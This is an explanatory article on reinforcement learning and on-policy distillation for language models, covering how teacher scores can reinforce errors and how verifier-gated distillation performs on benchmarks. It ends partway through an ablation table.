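# Verifier-gated teaching in language-model reinforcement learning, and how teachers reinforce wrong answers

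## Students, teachers and verifiers in language-model training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of text. They then adapt it to particular work, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training now uses the model's own attempts. The model answers a problem, the answer receives a score, and an update makes the text it wrote more or less probable in future.

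The score can come from a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects the finished response. It can also come from a teacher, typically a more capable language model, whose probabilities are used to score every token. A teacher gives far more feedback per attempt, and training with one can take much less compute. But teachers are sometimes wrong, and then their scores can push the student, the model being trained, toward a wrong answer or away from a right one. Verifier-gated teaching is meant to use the teacher's detailed feedback except on problems the teacher gets wrong. Whether this can work depends on the information in each kind of score.

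### Rewards from a verifier

A rollout is one complete response that a model writes to a training problem, including any reasoning before the final answer. The prefix is the part already written when the model chooses its next token. Because the model samples tokens at random, two rollouts on the same problem usually differ, and one may reach the right answer while the other does not.

A verifier may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run submitted code against tests. Its verdict is usually a single bit, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and is sometimes wrong. Training on such verdicts has been called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) since *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models. The common practice had been to grade responses with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a fixed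 checking function that gives a set reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise.

A reward of 1 or 0 still has to become an instruction about how far to move the student. That signed number is the advantage: positive means "make this more likely", negative means "make this less likely". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes it by comparison. The student writes a group of $G$ rollouts on one problem, and in the simplest version of the method each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

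$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the student writes four rollouts and the verifier accepts one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 0.25 gives the accepted rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each of the other three −0.25. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so a mistaken step that did not make the accepted answer wrong gets +0.75, and a sound step early in a failed attempt gets −0.25.

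If all four rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the student learns nothing from the problem, even though the developer used compute to generate the rollouts. Every advantage is also 0 when all four succeed, so the student again learns nothing.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn the numbers above into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped this division, arguing that it gives extra weight to questions the student nearly always or almost never solves. The division makes no difference to a group whose answers all receive the same reward, because the advantages are already zero.

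Unanimous groups are common. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when the student solves the problem half the time, but about 66% when it solves it one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to measured solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged a training run on grade-school word problems with groups of four. Of 800 groups, 69% carried no signal, most of them because every rollout had failed.

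The loss of signal seems to matter considerably in practice. Across seven runs, Nie and colleagues' GRPO student, trained with groups of four, ended at 28.4% accuracy, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. Groups of eight raised accuracy to 81.7%, but larger groups also mean more rollouts per problem, so that comparison alone does not isolate the cause. When Nie and colleagues kept groups of four but gave every accepted rollout +1 and every rejected one −1, so that unanimous groups also contributed to the training signal, accuracy reached 73.8%.

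### Scores from a teacher

Distillation, the practice of training one model to reproduce another's behavior, is older than RLVR. In its standard form for language models, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token. Its weakness is that the student practices only on prefixes the teacher wrote. Helwig's *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, the 2026 documentation of a training library, describes a teacher that favors geometric proofs and a student that favors algebraic ones. The student learns how the teacher continues a geometric proof but keeps writing algebraic ones, for which it has had little guidance. Mistakes also compound. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can, in the worst case, lead to a total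 error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

On-policy distillation (OPD) has the student write the rollouts. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. The teacher then reads each rollout and, at every position, reports how probable it would have made the token that the student chose, given the same prefix. The advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

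where $\pi_T(y_t)$ is the teacher's probability for the student's token and $\pi_S(y_t)$ is the student's own. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) puts it, this measures how strongly the teacher's distribution favors the student's choice. If the student gave a token probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is $\log 2$, about +0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.30.

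The formula is asymmetric. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 can receive at most +0.11, however confident the teacher is. Penalties have no such limit and can be very large when the teacher gives a token a probability near zero.

Scoring text takes a teacher less compute than writing it, because the teacher can process existing text in a single pass. The scores can be used even before the student finishes a rollout. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

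Good teachers are often trained with RLVR. For the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) model series, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained specialists in separate domains with GRPO, then used OPD to merge more than ten teachers into one student. OPD entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the lab's previous model.

### Reverse KL and mode-seeking

The advantage in OPD comes from a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The measure is not symmetric. Reverse KL, the version most OPD work uses, averages over the student's choices:

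$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It measures how much less probability the teacher gives to the tokens the student would write than the student does. Tokens that the student never writes contribute nothing, even if the teacher would write them often. Forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the teacher's choices, so it heavily penalizes a student for leaving out anything the teacher would write.

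To illustrate the difference, suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives probability 0.499 to a token that starts an algebraic solution, 0.499 to one that starts a geometric solution, and 0.002 to one that doesn't lead to a solution. One student puts all its probability on the algebraic token. Another spreads its probability evenly over all three.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
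| Student with everything on the algebraic opening | 0.70 | infinite |
| Student with a third on each token | 1.44 | 0.39 |

Reverse KL favors the student that committed to one of the teacher's two good openings and abandoned the other. Forward KL favors the student that covered both, even though that student often writes the useless token. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" after the term "mode" for a peak in a probability distribution. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL penalizes the student for placing probability where the teacher has none, but not for dropping modes that the teacher covers. A student that copied the teacher's three probabilities exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot match the teacher fully or has not yet done so.

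Computing the whole sum at every position takes a lot of compute, since vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens. The usual shortcut uses only the token the student sampled, which gives the advantage formula above. The average of that advantage over the student's possible samples equals the negative of the reverse KL, so training the student to increase it reduces the divergence. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls this sampled-token version the most widely adopted one.

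Scoring only the sampled token has two drawbacks. *DeepSeek-V4* went back to the full vocabulary because single-token estimates were noisy and often made training unstable. A negative score also doesn't identify a better token. Song and Zheng explain that the update then raises the student's scores for the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a token with high probability under the teacher but almost none under the student is raised very little.

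### A stronger model, or the same model with the solution

In the arrangement described so far, the teacher is a separate network, usually a stronger one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a separate network with on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher under different prompts. The student's prompt contains only the problem, for example to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution (differentiate to get $6x + 2$, substitute, get 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way after understanding that solution. The teacher uses this longer prompt only to compute probabilities for the student's rollout, and generates no text itself.

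A copy with extra information of this sort is a privileged teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes the teacher and student as one model in two contextual roles, with the teacher typically given a verified solution. Other methods give it a demonstration, or error messages from running the student's code. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) use the same weights for both roles, so any difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities must come from the added context. That difference is the entire training signal. They train with forward KL, and Zhao and colleagues allow several divergences, so not every method with a teacher is mode-seeking, although the common OPD objective is.

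Zhao and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter student trained this way performed about as well as one trained with GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. Much of that reduction probably comes from the experiment's length limits, which were 1,024 tokens per rollout for this method and 16,384 for GRPO. But a teacher's scores make the shorter limit possible, because they do not depend on the rollout reaching an answer.

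### Dense scores and outcome rewards

A verifier gives a sparse signal, since a rollout may run to thousands of tokens and receive one number that doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of each game. The teacher's signal is dense because every token gets its own score, even on problems that the student always fails.

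The verifier's signal depends on the outcome. In a mixed GRPO group, accepted rollouts always have positive advantages and rejected ones always have negative advantages. The OPD formula contains only two probabilities, the teacher's and the student's. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), which proposes one of the gates, starts from the observation that the teacher's score measures how far the student is from the teacher and has no term that depends on whether the answer is correct. This is also true when a privileged teacher has a reference solution in its prompt. The solution may well improve the teacher's probabilities, but the formula does not check them against it.

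In an example from Thinking Machines, a problem asks about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the problem as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger model that solves the problem correctly, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. A verifier cannot provide that kind of detail. The teacher did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the reasoning already in the prefix.

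The same post calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behavior that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". That is true, but a student that perfectly matches a mistaken teacher also gets a low value.

Since the two signals have opposite strengths, many developers use both. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using sparse rewards to train models that can explore and discover better behavior, and dense teacher scores to compress that behavior into a student. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead describes adding an outcome-based advantage to the teacher's score at each token, and Helwig's library by default adds a task-reward loss to the distillation loss. When the signals are added, the teacher's score still applies to every problem, including those the teacher gets wrong. A large enough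 outcome term can offset a bad score, but the term is zero in a unanimous GRPO group, so the student then learns only from the teacher's scores.

A verifier gate is a rule that uses the verifier's results to determine whether the student trains on the teacher's signal. In one direct form, the teacher writes a few of its own answers to the problem, and the student trains on the teacher's scores only if enough of those answers pass the verifier's check.

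## How a teacher can reinforce a wrong answer

A token's advantage in on-policy distillation does not depend on whether the token is correct, so training can do harm in three ways. In active reinforcement, the teacher gives a wrong token more probability than the student does, so training makes the error more likely. In erasure, the teacher gives a correct token less probability than the student does, so training makes the correct step less likely. In failure to correct, a rollout has already gone wrong and both models give its next tokens similar probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero and the student gets almost no training signal to correct the error.

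### One decisive token

Suppose the student reaches a step where the next token determines the answer, such as a choice between adding and subtracting. The student assigns somewhat more probability to the right token, but the teacher, given the same prefix, assigns high probability to a wrong one.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.3 |
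| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| Any other | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.4 |

If the student samples the right token, the advantage of −2.3 makes that token less likely next time (erasure). If it samples the wrong token, the advantage of +1.1 makes the error more likely (active reinforcement). Both updates move the student toward the mistake, so sampling more rollouts does not average it out. If training continued until the student matched the teacher here, the right token's probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The reverse KL at this position would fall from about 1.1 to zero, so a developer who watched only the distillation loss would see steady improvement.

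The student's own probability for the wrong token also matters. Language models compute a raw score, or logit, for each token and convert the logits to probabilities. On average, one update changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

$$\pi_S(v)\,\bigl(A(v) - \bar{A}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the student's average advantage at that position, here about −1.1. The wrong token's logit rises by 0.3 × 2.2, or about 0.66, times the learning rate. Had the student given the wrong token a probability of only 0.001 and the right one 0.799, the wrong token's advantage would be much larger, at +6.8, but its expected push would be only about 0.009. The student would almost never sample the token, so the teacher would almost never get to reward it.

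In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting a known error in teachers from four model families. The task was to score eight items and return a list with one entry per item. After fine-tuning on doctored examples, each teacher ended the list after the seventh item in about a fifth of its samples. Before training, the students made this mistake at most once in 808 samples. After 42 steps of training with reverse KL, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. With forward KL, whose update lacks the student-probability factor, it rose by 13 to 23 percentage points.

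Reverse KL gave much less protection if the student already made the error occasionally. In one model family, a starting rate of 0.11% was enough for the student to reach at least half the teacher's error rate within the same 42 steps. A student could also learn the error through a related habit. One student often ran past the end of the list, and the faulty teacher's scores corrected this but also taught it to stop too early. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well without teaching the student to stop early. Longer training also weakened the protection. Over 210 steps, three of eight runs that started from a clean student picked up the error.

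These errors were planted at a single decision, and the formula predicted the direction of the changes better than their speed. Still, the results suggest that the usual form of on-policy distillation is most dangerous for mistakes the student already makes some of the time, which are probably common on moderately difficult problems. Ordinary evaluation can also miss the damage. When Li and colleagues' Qwen3 students always took the most probable token, their outputs looked nearly perfect, but sampled outputs contained the error at the teacher's rate.

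Erasure is harder to count because even a good teacher will give many correct rollouts a negative total score. The average advantage at any position equals the negative of the reverse KL, so it cannot be positive. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's total score conflicted with the verifier's verdict on 49% of rollouts in one setting and 68% in another, mostly because correct rollouts received negative scores. Those percentages probably overstate the harm.

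A fairer test is whether the teacher scores correct rollouts higher than incorrect ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, calculated that difference for four teachers of the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. The teacher that solved problems most accurately, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, gave incorrect rollouts the higher average score throughout training. Its student's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems stayed near 2%. A smaller GRPO-trained teacher produced the best student. It also scored incorrect rollouts higher at first, but this reversed during training. Four teachers and one student are a small sample, but they show that a model can be good at solving problems and still be poor at scoring another model's answers.

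### Agreement on a failed path

The teacher in the ice-cube example let the wrong final answer pass because it followed from the prefix. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) measured how much of a failed rollout a teacher lets pass in this way. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Ma drew eight separate samples of 32 mathematics problems, and the student wrote four responses to each problem, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. A rule-based verifier checked the final answers, and the teacher scored every token before any training.

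Ma classed each token by how far the two models diverged on it. With $\rho$ as the teacher's probability divided by the student's, the measure was

$$d = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they part in either direction. Tokens with $d$ of at most 0.15 counted as agreement. This allows the teacher's probability to be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.65 times the student's, or an advantage between roughly −0.6 and +0.5.

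Agreement on failed rollouts made up 67.84% of all response tokens. For a second pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the share was 67.68%. Much of that total reflects how often the students failed. Failed responses were also longer, at about 1,270 tokens against 793 for successful ones in the Qwen3 experiment. The last two columns below divide Ma's figures by the number of tokens in each kind of rollout, which removes both effects.

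| | Student accuracy | Agreement on failed rollouts, share of all tokens | Agreement within failed rollouts | Agreement within successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 pair | 36.2% | 67.84% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 pair | 32.1% | 67.68% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 pair, problems the teacher always solved | 86.9% | 14.76% | 93% | 94% |

The teacher agreed with the student almost as often when the student was failing as when it was succeeding. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, solved only 38% of these problems per attempt under the settings used, barely more than the student, but agreement within failed rollouts was just as high on problems it could solve reliably (bottom row). Ma selected these by having the teacher attempt 4,997 problems four times each and keeping the 1,033 it solved every time. The share of all tokens drops to 14.76% in that row because the student failed far less often on these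 easier problems. A teacher that can solve a problem from the beginning may still agree with most of a student's failed attempt.

These figures measure failure to correct much more than active reinforcement. A token in the agreement class has a small advantage by definition, so it cannot strongly reinforce an error. Any strong reinforcement on failed rollouts would have to be among the 5.96% of tokens where the Qwen3 models diverged. That group also includes tokens the teacher penalized, as a good teacher should, and $d$ does not distinguish them from tokens the teacher reinforced. About 6% is therefore an upper bound on strong reinforcement, though one decisive token in a thousand can be enough to ruin an answer. Similarly, 67.84% is an upper bound on missed corrections, because failed rollouts contain many sound tokens that the teacher ought to agree with, such as a restatement of the problem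 or valid algebra before the first slip.

Ma then tried three training methods on problems the teacher could solve, running each method twice for 150 steps. At the end of training, agreement on failed rollouts was 28.3% of tokens with plain distillation, 27.5% with failed rollouts dropped from the distillation loss, and 33.4% with an added term that made correct rollouts more probable relative to incorrect ones on the same problem. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than two points, too small a difference to rank the methods with only two runs each.

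Ma attributes the lack of progress to these methods having no way to detect where the rollout went wrong. A valid step before the first error and a useless step after it can have the same divergence and the same failed outcome, so any rule that uses only divergence and outcome must treat them alike. To separate them, a developer would need more information, such as a correctness label for each step or a test of whether the teacher can still reach the right answer from that point.

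Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found signs that a near-zero signal can do harm beyond wasting compute. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, mostly with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, on 904 problems the student could not reliably solve. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student moved closer to the teacher by the KL measure. They suggest that a teacher reading a prefix containing an error trains the student to continue the same faulty reasoning.

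The size of the effect is very uncertain. The main test had only 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. One of the eight configurations imitated reference solutions directly. Accuracy fell in all five of the most comparable configurations, but that result alone is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the declines.

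### Why the teacher's confidence cannot replace a check

If teachers usually had low confidence when they were wrong, this problem would be much smaller. A teacher that assigned a probability of 0.4 to each of the two main tokens in the earlier example would produce advantages of only −0.2 and +0.3. Developers could also ignore the teacher wherever its confidence was low, without needing a verifier.

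A diagnostic in *Verify Before You Distill* suggests that this would work poorly. The teachers wrote ten answers to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, and a verifier checked them all. A prompt counted as reliable if at least 70% of its answers passed. The diagnostic used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the teacher's confidence separated reliable prompts from the rest. AUROC is the probability that the teacher was more confident on a randomly chosen reliable prompt than on a randomly chosen unreliable one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

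Confidence scored 0.51 on code, so it was practically useless there. On mathematics it scored 0.73, so it was informative but still put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

In the same diagnostic, on prompts where fewer than half the answers passed, the teacher's most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time on code and 61% on mathematics. A developer who trusted that answer would usually have trusted a wrong one. But an answer picked at random from the same prompts would also be wrong more than half the time, so these rates don't show that more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. On mathematics, choosing by confidence may even have helped a little.

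The diagnostic covers answers the teachers wrote themselves, whereas distillation uses the probabilities they assign to the student's text. Ma's data allow a related test of whether agreement between the models on that text could replace checking the outcome. Of the tokens on which the models agreed, 26.6% came from successful rollouts, compared with 21.3% of those on which they diverged, a difference too small to be of much use. Both results favor checking outcomes directly, as a verifier gate does.

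### High scores for degenerate text

A teacher can also give high scores to text that is not even a plausible wrong answer. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as its teacher and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. After 100 rounds, 99.4% of the student's responses to competition problems reached the limit, up from 4.1% before training, and 38% were severely repetitive, up from 4.2%. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, still far below the teacher's 19.6%. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

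Signs of the problem appeared before the first update. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the average advantage the teacher gave their tokens. Almost none of the top tenth were correct, and many were overlong or repetitive. One of them, to a question about a walk to a coffee shop, consists almost entirely of the fragment "T 10" repeated 2,043 times.

A likely reason is that loops are easy to predict. Once the same few tokens have appeared many times, both models give the next repetition a high probability, so the advantage stays near zero. The student's ordinary reasoning has a negative average advantage, so a loop can score higher. In an experiment in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), when Qwen3-8B took over from a student's repetitive text, it continued the repetition in 93% of cases. A teacher that fails to correct a loop therefore reinforces it, because training penalizes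 the student's other text more than the loop.

Averaging the advantage over a rollout's tokens, as many implementations do, can make this worse. Wang and colleagues point out that padding then dilutes a penalty. A failed solution of 500 tokens with a total advantage of −200 averages −0.4 per token, but adding 3,500 filler tokens that score zero brings the average to −0.05. In their runs, the average advantage kept rising while accuracy fell. One student's responses instead shrank to a few safe opening words that the teacher scored well, followed by an early stop.

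Researchers do not agree on a single cause of the growth in response length. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, had earlier reported sudden growth and attributed it to an objective that implicitly favors long, repetitive rollouts. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) attributes the growth to a mismatch between the tokens that the teacher and student use to end a response. With this mismatch, training penalizes the student for stopping, so responses can lengthen even if the teacher does not favor repetition. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rapidly growing responses, frequent truncation and falling task performance in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, so the problem is not confined to very small students.

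Not every pairing collapses. With a different teacher and student, both with 1.5 billion parameters, Cui and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 20.9% to 37.1% with no severe repetition. That teacher's scores had favored correct and shorter responses from the start. The training loss settled just as smoothly in the run that collapsed, so the loss curve did not distinguish the two runs.

Changing which responses the student trained on helped, even with the same teacher. When Cui and colleagues excluded responses that hit the length limit from the loss, average accuracy on four competition sets rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the sampled responses remained in the loss. Starting from a student already trained with supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%, but that student was stronger to begin with. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*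 (2026) proposes cutting a rollout short once the two models have agreed closely for too long. All of these remedies act on the student's text, since the problem was there and would not have been visible in the teacher's own responses.

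## Testing the teacher's own answer before it may supervise

Developers were training students on checked teacher solutions well before on-policy distillation became common. In these older methods, a teacher writes complete solutions, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and the student learns to reproduce only the solutions whose answers match.

### Filtering written solutions

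In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a single model as both teacher and student. They gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each training problem. They threw away the attempts with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until accuracy levelled off.

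Training with the filter alone eventually stalls, because problems the model never solves add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore retried each failed problem with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, then trained on the resulting reasoning with the hint removed. This resembles later privileged teachers, except that the copy of the model that sees the answer writes text instead of scoring it. With both steps, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly.

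The filtering step became known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) used it to collect, for the same problem, several correct solutions that set up the equations differently. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the version with a separate teacher, in which a model such as GPT-4 writes perhaps ten solutions to each problem and the developer keeps the correct ones. Easy problems end up with more solutions than hard ones. A problem the teacher never solves may disappear from training, as happens in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026).

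All of this assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state, that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better than reasoning which doesn't. That assumption is unreliable when the right answer is easy to guess. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tried the STaR method on logic puzzles with a 13-billion-parameter model and found that training on every attempt with a right answer brought no meaningful improvement.

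The filter can also let through unwanted text that the verifier never examines. In a code-training example from *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a 6,945-token response contains a correct program followed by unrelated code about Android permissions. The verifier extracts and runs only the program, so the response passes, and the student learns to imitate all of it.

### What changes when the teacher scores the student's text

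In filtered imitation, the student copies text that the verifier accepts, whereas in on-policy distillation it trains on its own text. Radevski and colleagues use this difference to explain why a flawed solution does less damage in self-distillation than in imitation. Imitation copies every token of the solution, including wrong final steps, while self-distillation uses the solution only to adjust the targets for tokens the student wrote.

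A developer can still ask the teacher to solve the problem and check its answer, but that answer is now only a test of the teacher. The student never trains on it, so stray Android code in it would do no harm. However, the developer has to infer from a correct answer that the teacher's scores for the student's attempt are good. Filtered imitation doesn't need that inference.

If the teacher can't solve a problem, filtered imitation has nothing to train on, but in on-policy training the student has already written several rollouts, which the verifier can score directly.

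### How the gate works

Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation (TGOPD), the method that *Verify Before You Distill* proposes, makes one decision per problem:

1. The student writes four rollouts. Meanwhile the teacher writes three answers to the same problem, called probes.
2. The verifier checks the probes. The pass rate $q$ is the fraction it accepts, so $q$ can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
3. If $q$ is at least 2/3, the gate opens. Every token in the student's rollouts receives the usual distillation advantage, multiplied by a constant.
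4. If $q$ is lower, the gate closes. The student's rollouts receive GRPO advantages, computed from the verifier's verdicts on them without the division by the standard deviation.

With $g$ equal to 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, the advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = g\,A^{\text{OPD}}_{i,t} + (1-g)\,A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i}$$

One of the two terms is always zero, so this is not a weighted mixture, though it looks like one. *Verify Before You Distill* keeps the signals separate because blending them would require an arbitrary mixing weight.

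The strict separation has drawbacks whether the gate is open or closed. When it is open, the verifier's verdicts on the student's rollouts have no effect, so a correct rollout that the teacher scores badly still becomes less likely. When it is closed and all four rollouts fail, the student gets no signal from either the teacher or the verifier. The gate also doesn't compare the teacher with the student, so it opens for a teacher that passes two of three probes even if the student has just solved the problem in all four rollouts.

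### How often the gate opens

Let $R$ be the teacher's true success rate on a problem, meaning the probability that the verifier accepts a single probe. The gate opens if exactly two probes pass, which has probability $3R^2(1-R)$, or if all three do, which has probability $R^3$. The sum is

$$P(\text{open}) = 3R^2(1-R) + R^3 = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

The first row below evaluates this formula. The other rows give the corresponding probabilities for gates with five probes.

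| Passes required | $R = 0.3$ | $R = 0.5$ | $R = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| One of five | 0.832 | 0.969 | over 0.999 |
| Three of five | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.991 |
| Five of five | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.590 |

With three probes, a teacher that solves a problem only 30% of the time ($R = 0.3$) still gets to supervise it more than one time in five. The gate can still greatly reduce the share of supervised problems that the teacher usually fails. Suppose a teacher has a success rate of 0.9 on 80% of the problems and 0.3 on the other 20%. The gate would open on about 82% of all problems, and only about 5% of those would be ones the teacher usually fails. About one in eight rejections would be of a problem the teacher handles well.

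These calculations treat the verifier's verdict as the definition of success, so any errors the verifier makes are already part of $R$.

### Results against ungated distillation

*Verify Before You Distill* tests the method on two student models, Qwen3.5-4B and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in mathematics, code and instruction following. A separate student trains in each domain, and its teacher is the same starting model after GRPO training in that domain. The seven benchmarks are three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT), two coding tests (LiveCodeBench and OJBench) and two instruction-following tests (IFBench and IFEval). The table gives the average over all seven.

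| | 4B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.91 | 58.74 |
| Ungated distillation | 54.57 | 62.44 |
| RG-OPD | 56.29 | 62.06 |
| TrOPD | 56.51 | 62.66 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 |
| Teachers | 57.59 | 64.94 |

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes RG-OPD, a gate that uses the verifier's verdict on the student's own rollout. TrOPD has no verifier and changes the training objective on tokens where the teacher and student diverge too far.

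TGOPD beat ungated distillation by 2.10 points at 4B and 1.09 at 35B. It beat the best competing method, TrOPD, by only 0.16 points at 4B and 0.87 at 35B. The 35B lead over TrOPD comes entirely from LiveCodeBench, where TGOPD scored 64.0 and TrOPD 57.8, and the two methods' averages on the other six benchmarks are nearly identical.

Whether such gaps mean anything depends on how much the scores would vary between repeated training runs. *Verify Before You Distill* averages 64 evaluation runs for each AIME score, 32 for HMMT and six for LiveCodeBench, but uses one run for each of the other three benchmarks. It reports no results from repeated training with different random seeds.

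Other work gives a rough idea of the likely variation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) repeated one distillation run with three seeds, and the scores on a composite of competition mathematics sets had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. For the gated variants in *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points just from rescoring the same model on 30 AIME problems.

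If each method's average has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The lead of 0.16 is then noise and the lead of 0.87 is weak evidence, while the 2.10-point gain over ungated distillation is probably real. The gains are also reassuringly consistent, as TGOPD had the higher average in all six combinations of domain and model size and in two runs that trained one student on all three domains. If the gate had no effect, eight independent comparisons would all favor it only once in 256 times.

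The single-domain results have limited practical value because the teachers, shown in the bottom row of the table, are the same size as the students and did better on average than any student distilled from them. A developer who needed a model for only one domain could deploy the teacher. Distillation is more clearly useful when one student must combine several specialists. In that setting, the gate raised the average from 53.40 to 54.54 at 4B and from 60.99 to 61.94 at 35B.

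### Separating the gate from the extra reinforcement learning

TGOPD removes the teacher from some problems and uses GRPO on them instead, so GRPO alone could be responsible for the gains. A mask-only version separates the two effects by using the same gate to remove the teacher without replacing it with anything.

| | No gate | Mask only | Gate with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
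| Mathematics, 35B | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
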